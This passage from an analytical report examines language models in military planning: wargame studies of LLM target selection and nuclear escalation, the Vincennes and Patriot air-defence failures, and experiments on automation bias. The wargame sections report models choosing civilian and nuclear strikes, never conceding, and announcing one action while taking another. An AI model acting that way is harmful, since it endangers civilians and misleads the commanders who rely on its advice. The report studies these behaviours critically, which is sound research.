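Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which students on a course for Army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, though the lead facilitator thought they should have considered it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent.

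The exercise only weakly supports such a general claim. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students missed it too, and Chinese threats to Taiwan do appear in the text that models train on. The model might have raised the threat if someone had asked what the proposal left out. The executive officer at Fort Polk used a tool in roughly this way, asking it for awkward questions about a plan people had already made. Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that more prompting would have helped, but they report no test of this and call their evidence anecdotal.

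### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a way to decide which of these jobs to give to a machine. They distinguish prediction, which means inferring missing information from the information one has, from judgment, which means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, they argue that better machine prediction makes human judgment more important. Machines may replace people where a decision is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but Goldfarb and Lindsay think these conditions are rare in war.

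Suppose the brigade's engineers can blow up a bridge now or leave it standing. If they blow it up, the brigade loses a crossing that it wants for its own advance next week. If they leave it and the enemy gets there first, the enemy escapes. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy gets there first, *E* the harm if it escapes, and *B* the harm of losing the bridge. Blowing it up is the better choice when

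*pE* > *B*, or *p* > *B*/*E*.

Software can estimate *p* from good data on the enemy's position and speed, but not *B*/*E*, because that ratio depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. A commander who thinks an escape would be three times as bad as losing the bridge should blow it up when *p* is above one third. One who thinks an escape would be five times as bad should do so when *p* is above one fifth. If the forecast is one in four, only the second commander should blow up the bridge, and a more accurate forecast would not settle their disagreement.

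The division of labour at Fort Polk broadly fits this. The tools collected facts and drafted documents, and the commander decided what to risk. Travel time fits less well, because it is a prediction that anyone can check, and the tools got it wrong by up to an hour. A language model can be a poor tool for a well-defined problem. Wilcox and Metcalf report that earlier experiments at the War College found such models unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography. A staff would do better to use an ordinary route-planning program for the march table.

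The two terms also explain little about where options come from. A commander can have perfect forecasts for two plans, know exactly what each outcome is worth to him, and still lose because nobody thought of a third plan. The Marine students used models to help come up with options, while the captains at Fort Polk did this themselves. Goldfarb and Lindsay do leave people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make, and the students who forgot Taiwan failed at that task.

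A larger difficulty is that a language model usually gives the commander more than a forecast. Donovan produced a plan, which, like the choice between the town and the ford, already puts some aims ahead of others. An agent like those in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* makes such tradeoffs again each time it reorders its tasks. The commander still has the authority to decide, but the advice he receives already combines predictions with judgments about which aims matter more.

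*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the economics and institutions behind military automation, points out that cheaper bread increases demand for butter and jam. In the same way, when AI makes drafts easier to produce, demand grows for people who can check them. The captains of the 101st reached a similar conclusion from experience. They want every brigade to name a validator for each type of document before it adopts AI tools, and they think a brigade that skips this step is worse off than one with no AI.

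Brookings adds that even junior personnel will have to understand politics and local conditions to guide the software. An enemy would then have good reason to attack their understanding, or to change the problem once the software has become good at solving the old one.

### Choosing targets in a simulated air war

Researchers can look for any unstated priorities in a model's recommendations by letting the model make all the decisions. Drinkall (2025) did this for target selection in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, to learn what might happen if armed forces used language models to generate courses of action. He cites Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that began in 2025 and is meant to draft plans and test them in automated wargames.

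Each simulation had six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. A single language model played all six, and after each turn a separate model summarised what had happened. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of thirty, which ran from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list had five military targets, five civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a railway station and a power facility. Drinkall ran each of three models thirty times, ten in each of three regional settings.

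He counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and gave each of these targets an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks on similar places. For example, a strike on a bridge counted as 5 casualties and one on a residential city as 221.

| | LLaMA-3.1 (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemini-2.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
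| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The strike figures are counts for all six countries combined, although Drinkall calls them "rates". The casualty figures cover only strikes on civilian and dual-use objects. Deliberate attacks on civilian objects break the principle of distinction in international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. Strikes on dual-use objects may be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

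Six countries with three actions each per turn could take at most 252 actions over 14 turns. If they had picked from the list at random, about 42 of these would have been strikes on civilian targets. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time. This is only slightly reassuring, because a human planner who proposed bombing a hospital in one plan out of a hundred would soon be dismissed.

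For every model, the results work out to an average of four to six civilian strikes per run, counting only runs that had any. So the models seem to have differed mainly in how often a run had civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those runs had. The numbers are small, though, and Gemini-2.5's 27 civilian strikes came from only five runs. In Drinkall's own tests, the number of civilian strikes differed significantly between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, but not between GPT-4o and either of them. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

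Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, because half of them were strikes. He also had no human players for comparison. The difference between models is more reliable evidence, because they were tested in identical conditions. He concludes that an armed force choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That seems right in principle, although the models he tested are now old and were the ordinary commercial versions. Scale AI has adapted a Llama 3 model for military planning, and the adaptation could have made its choice of targets more or less risky.

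### National leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The thirty possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a failure of communication.

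At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, but the accident rule raised it to the top of the scale. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks.

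GPT-5.2 was more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, and to win, when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used them only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game that was decided. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of its games. Payne suspects that training made the model reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance, but he admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

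The results are better evidence of how models play this game than of what they would advise in a real crisis. Payne gave the models invented countries and conditions for victory, and in some scenarios told a player that its opportunity might not come again. A player has little reason to concede in a game that somebody has to win. But a real commander may also tell staff that time is short and defeat is unacceptable, so the change in GPT-5.2 matters to anyone who tests a model only in calm conditions.

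A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put single questions about nuclear policy to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, all from 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from 2026. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts, and gave each model every prompt five times. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which makes Donovan.

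In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Threats and use together made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference could reflect bias or real differences in the two countries' nuclear policies, which can't be separated using this design.

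Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Jensen and colleagues report a share of single answers, while Payne's 95 per cent is a share of whole games, each with many decisions. A typical game had about 16 turns and two players, or 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48.

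A choice that seems rare would thus turn up in almost half of the games. For it to turn up in 95 per cent of them, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent, so counting by game rather than by decision does not fully explain the result. An opponent who escalates, a losing position and a long list of nuclear options probably explain some of the remaining difference. Decisions within a game also affect one another, which the formula does not take into account.

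The models in the larger study often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some inconsistency was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. But a planning staff in a hurry may ask only once, and would then receive one recommendation, with reasons, and no sign that another run might have produced a different one.

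A model's answers can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

Neither study compares its models with people given the same choices. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That game had no nuclear options and used models that are now several generations old.

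### What simulations can show about a commander's limits

In all these simulations the models made decisions for a state, whereas a staff planner works for a commander. Drinkall compared the models' choices with the law, Payne compared them with theories of strategy, and Jensen and colleagues compared the models with one another. None measured whether a model keeps to the limits a particular commander has set. When a model in Payne's games announced one action and took another, it was trying to deceive an opponent rather than disobeying orders.

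The results show what models may do when left to choose. That matters when an order leaves something unspecified, because a model drafting a plan then has to make the choice itself. If it sometimes picks a hospital from a list of targets, a staff has reason to put the prohibition in writing and check for violations. The simulations cannot show how often this would happen in a headquarters, where the situation, the instructions and the people checking would all be different.

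A simulation could test an explicit limit on civilian casualties, such as the numerical limits U.S. forces have used. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to cause 35 civilian casualties needed approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense. By his own casualty values, all five civilian targets would exceed that number and none of the dual-use targets would. Researchers could write such a threshold into the model's orders, run the same conflict with and without it, and count how many strikes over the threshold the model orders without asking for approval.

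The researchers would have to run this test late in long games, when the model's side is losing and a deadline is close. Expected casualties rose over time in Drinkall's runs, and GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games depended on having no deadline, so a limit that holds early in a calm game may fail under these conditions. The researchers would also have to count how often the model refused strikes that the commander had allowed, since a model that never strikes would pass the test but be useless to the commander.

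Even a model that passed would have shown only that it stays within a stated limit against a simulated enemy. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on computing for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas objected that the software had to rely on assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could invalidate on the day of battle, and that nobody could test it in realistic conditions beforehand. The designers of a crisis simulation make similar assumptions about how an enemy behaves. In Drinkall's runs, the same model played all six countries, so no model was tested against a different one.

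## USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries: two air defence failures

The U.S. armed forces gave computers much of the work of air defence long before language models existed, and crews using two such systems, Aegis and Patriot, have killed airline passengers and friendly pilots by mistake. Aegis, the Navy's shipboard system, connects a radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Patriot does a similar job for the Army on land. Both track aircraft and missiles and sort them by rules that engineers wrote, rather than rules learned from data. Writers on automation tend to treat the Aegis case, from 1988, as an example of too little trust in a machine and the Patriot cases, from 2003, as examples of too much.

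### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10.17 local time Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iran's air force. About seven minutes later the Vincennes destroyed the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

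The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with the data Aegis recorded on tape.

| Minutes after take-off | Aegis data | What the crew entered or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 nautical miles away, transponder code Mode III 6760 | "Unknown-assumed enemy" |
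| 3 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Possible F-14 fighter |
| 5 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Radio warning to an "Iranian F-14" |
| 6 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Correct altitude, then falling altitude |
| 7 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Several later recalled about 7,800 feet |

A transponder is a radio on an aircraft that answers coded queries. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II, while any aircraft can answer in Mode III. Flight 655 sent only the Mode III code that the control tower had given it.

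Three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply on a separate indicator at his console. He announced a possible F-14 because the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. But the indicator picked up replies only from within a window of distance that the operator had to move by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the window stayed over the airfield as the aircraft flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since radio signals were travelling unusually far over the Gulf that day.

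Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen that the senior officers shared. The tactical information coordinator, who reported on air tracks, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III response, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

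The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that the coordinator called out that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the evidence to the story he expects. Fogarty also raised the possibility that the coordinator read out the range, which was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude.

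The captain's air warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on his screen, but he passed the report on. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own display. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Rogers decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

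The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the computer's data. The correct altitude would have removed one reason to fire, but Rogers could not have known from it that the aircraft was an airliner.

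### What Aegis showed about the aircraft's identity

Some recent accounts say that Aegis did give the captain the correct information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the system identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. They cite a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further in *What is Human in Judgment?*, writing that the crew rejected a correct identification. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

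The Navy's investigation supports the claim about climbing but not the claim about identity. Aegis had the correct position, course, speed, altitude and Mode III code for the aircraft, and no Mode II reply. The crew had entered the track's identity themselves, first as "unknown-assumed enemy" and then as F-14. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

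In the Gulf in 1988, a Mode III code with no Mode II reply was not enough to identify an aircraft as an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft had answered in every mode and sometimes followed airline routes. The crew had to decide what the code meant.

The published report has many deletions, including the section on the ship's automatic rules, so it does not rule out every possible automatic label. However, Fogarty listed only two specific conflicts between the computer's data and what Rogers heard: the Mode II reply and the descent. A civilian label from Aegis would have been the most important conflict, and it is hard to see why Fogarty would have left it out.

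The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, read similar data differently. One crewman judged the aircraft to be a flight carrying pilgrims. His captain saw it at 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat, partly because of its course and its lack of military radar signals. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight. Still, the comparison shows that someone could reach the right answer without a computer supplying it.

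### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the battery wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister reporting on the official inquiry to Parliament, said the battery had been following its self-defence rules. He listed a failure of the Tornado's transponder system among several contributory factors.

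The second aircraft was a U.S. Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, also died. The U.S. Army listed a third case, in which an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery but hurt nobody. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the F-16 before the attack.

Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two friendly aircraft out of eleven engagements is 18 per cent, the figure that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Software that is usually right can still produce a figure like this. Suppose that 10,000 friendly flights pass the batteries while the enemy fires ten missiles, and that the software mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. If it catches every missile, it will flag ten missiles and two friendly aircraft. One flagged track in six is friendly,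 even though the software has classified 99.98 per cent of the friendly flights correctly.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that the officers controlling Patriot batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had faded. The briefing also called for better ways for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

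The crews saw signs that the system was making mistakes. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), the television reporter Robert Riggs, who accompanied one battery, recalls false tracks that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Sometimes nothing was there, and sometimes the track was a friendly U.S. aircraft. The operators did not trust the system blindly, since they wondered which tracks were real, but knowing that some were false was not enough to identify them.

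The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance. It called the system a substantial success overall, but traced the incidents to a series of human and machine failures, including problems with displays, software and procedures, and an operating philosophy that did not suit the mission. SpaceNews reports that the panel also found that the batteries had too much autonomy and could not combine data from their own radar with data from other sensors on the battlefield. The problem was an old one, and in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel described it as "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the support to fix it.

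### How the Army and the Navy set the level of trust

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two services because Aegis and Patriot have much the same operating modes. In either system, an operator can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. The software can pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops it. Each service could therefore choose how far its crews should rely on the software.

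The Army chose to rely heavily on Patriot's automatic functions. A 2002 manual instructed crews to fight in automatic mode by default, on the grounds that they would have very little time to make decisions against ballistic missiles. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War further encouraged crews to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues argue that, as a result, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

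The operating mode only partly explains these failures. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, so a rule requiring human confirmation would not have saved those aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army, concluded that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew is badly trained.

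The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify an air track and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns that the transponder equipment may be malfunctioning, but it also requires the crew to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. Crews who follow this advice will doubt the equipment, but that doubt will not delay their firing.

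The comparison is useful, but it cannot isolate the effect of doctrine. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so it may reflect lessons from the shooting. The missions also differed, since Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles while the Vincennes was in a gunfight near an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. And one Navy disaster is not enough to show whether the Navy's approach causes a particular kind of error. The firmer conclusion is that a service can decide how much its crews rely on a machine through its choice of default mode, staffing and drills, and that it should do so deliberately.

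### Were the crews too trusting or too sceptical?

People began to blame the Vincennes crew and clear the computer before the inquiry published its findings. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that, according to Pentagon sources, overwrought sailors had misread good radar data. "Under-trust" is a later name for much the same explanation, and the best evidence for it is the air warfare adviser's testimony that data meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable.

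But he never looked at the data, so he could not have weighed it against his colleagues' reports and rejected it. The F-14 label came from the identification supervisor trusting an electronic indicator that was pointing at the wrong place, so the crew did not distrust electronics in general. On the usual definitions, the supervisor over-relied on a machine, and minutes later his colleagues ignored a better one.

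Different parts of the Aegis console deserved different amounts of trust, so it is misleading to speak of trust in the system as a whole. The altitude reading was very reliable. The transponder indicator was reliable only if the operator had moved its window. The identity label was only as reliable as the judgement of the person who had typed it in, but on the large screen it looked like information from the system. A crew told to trust the system more might also have trusted the F-14 label more.

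Better displays and procedures would have helped at several points, whatever the crew's attitude to automation. The large screen could not show altitude, so the senior officers depended on someone reading it out. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to that screen and considering a way to make the indicator's window follow the selected track. He also found that the radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and recommended including the aircraft's Mode III code, which the Vincennes had on its screens throughout the flight.

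Over-trust describes the Patriot shootings better, because crews accepted labels that were false. But it is not obvious what a more sceptical crew could have done. Operators had poor communication with aircraft, no combined picture from other sensors and, in the Tornado's case, no working transponder reply to check. A crew that merely doubted more of its tracks would have let some missiles through, and any anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar. To tell which labels were false, the operators needed information that their equipment and procedures did not give them.

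*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for causes still further from the crews. It argues that in both cases the choices senior procurement officials and contractors made about software development were central to the risk of an accident, although human error played a part. The fixed window on the Vincennes and the unsuitable displays on Patriot are consistent with this argument. Doctrine still matters, because training determines whether a crew will notice a fault the designers left in. But the argument suggests that retraining crews is a poor substitute for repairing a fault the service already knows about.

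### What changes when the system learns from data

Much of this applies to any decision-support system. A battlefield map that combines many sources can show a guess someone typed in and a sensor reading with the same symbol, as the large screen on the Vincennes did, so it should mark where each label came from. When targets are rare among many friendly or civilian objects, a high share of even an accurate classifier's alarms will be false, as could happen with Patriot.

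Another shared danger is treating a repeated report as independent confirmation. Three other crew members supported the claim that Flight 655 was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If each of two observers has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second merely repeats the first, both will be wrong 5 per cent of the time. A fusion system that counts the same mistaken report twice will produce a more confident result without any additional evidence.

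The methods investigators and engineers use to find and repair faults carry over less well to learned classifiers. Patriot identified a track by applying rules to its location, speed, transponder replies and electronic emissions, so engineers can look up which rule an aircraft satisfied and change it. A learned classifier has no such list of rules. Engineers can record its inputs and outputs, but the reason for an error may remain unclear, and retraining the model to correct one mistake can introduce others. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in 2005 that evaluating Patriot required simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A learned system would need that kind of test again after every retraining.

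The errors of learned systems may also be harder to see. A Patriot operator might become suspicious of a missile track that appeared from nowhere, but Kahn and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that current AI systems' mistakes are often plausible rather than obvious. They also cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. On the Vincennes, a glance at the right screen would have corrected the altitude because the stored figure was true, whereas if a learned system's stored answer is false, checking the screen again will only show the same false answer and seem to confirm it.

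A learned system could attempt the identification that Aegis did not make. Trained on the flight paths of airliners and fighters, it might have labelled Flight 655 "airliner, 80 per cent". Rogers would then have had an identification to accept or reject; the recent accounts wrongly suppose he had one. He would also have needed to know whether the 80 per cent figure was accurate for a late flight climbing out of a shared airfield towards a gun battle, and to decide whether a one-in-five chance of an attack justified firing.

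## Experiments on cadets, soldiers and the public

Experiments let researchers repeat similar decisions under different conditions, whereas the officers who investigated the Vincennes shooting could not rerun the engagement with a warier crew or a better display. Researchers decide in advance whether the advice will be right, give it to hundreds of people and count how many follow it. The experiments are much less realistic than combat because nobody dies when a participant gets an answer wrong.

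### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. The participants came from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Each participant learned to compare the shapes of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail. Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten real rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser offered its own identification after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

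The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether it was right or wrong. In about one in nine rounds, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

Most people were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. They changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, which sounds like a low rate, but in many of those rounds the adviser agreed with them. Suppose that a person's first answer is right with probability *a*, and that the advice is right half the time regardless. The chance that the two conflict is

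½*a* + ½(1 − *a*) = ½,

however skilled the person is. So people may have given way in as many as 46 per cent of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed with them.

Participants who were surer of themselves changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points on average. Most of that effect came from participants whose trust in AI was already above the median, and the description had little effect on those who distrusted it. Publishing test results may therefore do little to persuade sceptical officers.

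### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

To test this, they scored each participant from 0 to 1 on familiarity with AI, such as following news about it, on knowledge, using two quiz questions, and on experience with programming and AI products. They combined the three scores into an index of AI background. Their statistical model predicts these rates of changing an answer after AI advice:

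| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The evidence for the rise is better than the evidence for the fall. For a person with index score *x*, the model adds 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² to the log-odds of a change, meaning the logarithm of the chance of changing divided by the chance of not changing. This expression is largest at

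*x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42.

Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The 16 per cent at the far end is for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the same coefficients give about 19 per cent, roughly the rate for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the study has little evidence about experts.

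The curve also shows only how often people changed their answers, so a low rate among the knowledgeable could mean that they spot bad advice or that they ignore all advice. The paper's appendix gives more direct evidence, from people who did poorly in practice and then changed an answer. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes were from wrong to right rather than from right to wrong, as one would expect from chance. Among those with the most, nearly 70 per cent were. This suggests that knowing about AI helped people choose which advice to take, although there can't have been many participants who knew a great deal about AI and were also bad at recognising aircraft.

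### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a small amount of course credit, which they received regardless of their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

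The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, one of the aircraft's three features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice against the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third algorithm aversion. On their reading, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled, but just as likely to turn down good advice. They had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, but had proposed competing hypotheses about automation bias because earlier research left it unclear whether cadets would show more or less of it.

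These percentages are shares of all the trials analysed, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The advice was wrong about half the time. Civilians therefore followed wrong advice in 143 of about 796 trials (half of 1,592), or 18 per cent, and cadets in 20 of about 258, or about 8 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a model to the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and views and knowledge of AI. The predicted rates were 18.2 per cent for civilians (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1).

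These are the better figures to quote, because the shares of all trials depend on how often the adviser is wrong. If only one piece of advice in ten had been wrong, cadets with the same 8.3 per cent tendency to follow wrong advice would have done so in 0.8 per cent of all trials, and would have looked far more careful.

If correct advice also made up about half the trials, the same calculation suggests that civilians rejected 718 of 796 pieces of correct advice, or 90 per cent, and cadets rejected 89 per cent. This is strange, because civilians would then have followed 18 per cent of the wrong advice but only 10 per cent of the correct advice, in rounds where they could see enough to check it.

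A likely explanation is that many of these "rejections" were agreements. If a participant says "enemy", the AI says "enemy" and the aircraft is an enemy, the participant has no reason to switch, but would still be counted among those who did not switch. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. However, the civilians had five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, so about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easy trials should have had AI advice. Leaving out the agreements should have removed about half of them, but the table has 1,592.

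If that is right, the 45 per cent figures are a poor measure of how often people turned down a real correction, and cadets and civilians may differ more than their nearly equal figures suggest. Suppose each group receives 100 pieces of correct advice and changes its answer ten times, so that each is recorded as making 90 "rejections". If the civilians' first answers were wrong 40 times and the cadets' 20 times, the civilians refused 30 of 40 corrections and the cadets only 10 of 20.

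Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Their comparison of advisers points that way, since across the experiment both groups changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, and if anything slightly more often for the AI. Resisting correction from any adviser shows stubbornness or confidence rather than a particular aversion to algorithms.

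The experiment also measured only errors of commission. When no advice came, participants' first answers stood, so they had no chance to notice something the system had missed. The cadets' results therefore do not show whether they would avoid errors of omission, such as that of the officer who leaves the ford unwatched because his screen shows nothing there.

### Did training make the difference?

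Defense One (2026) reported the study as good news, saying that cadets "can be trained" to be more suitably sceptical of AI. Training may well explain the result, since West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. But the researchers did not test cadets before and after a course, or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and they write that the causal mechanism is beyond the paper's scope.

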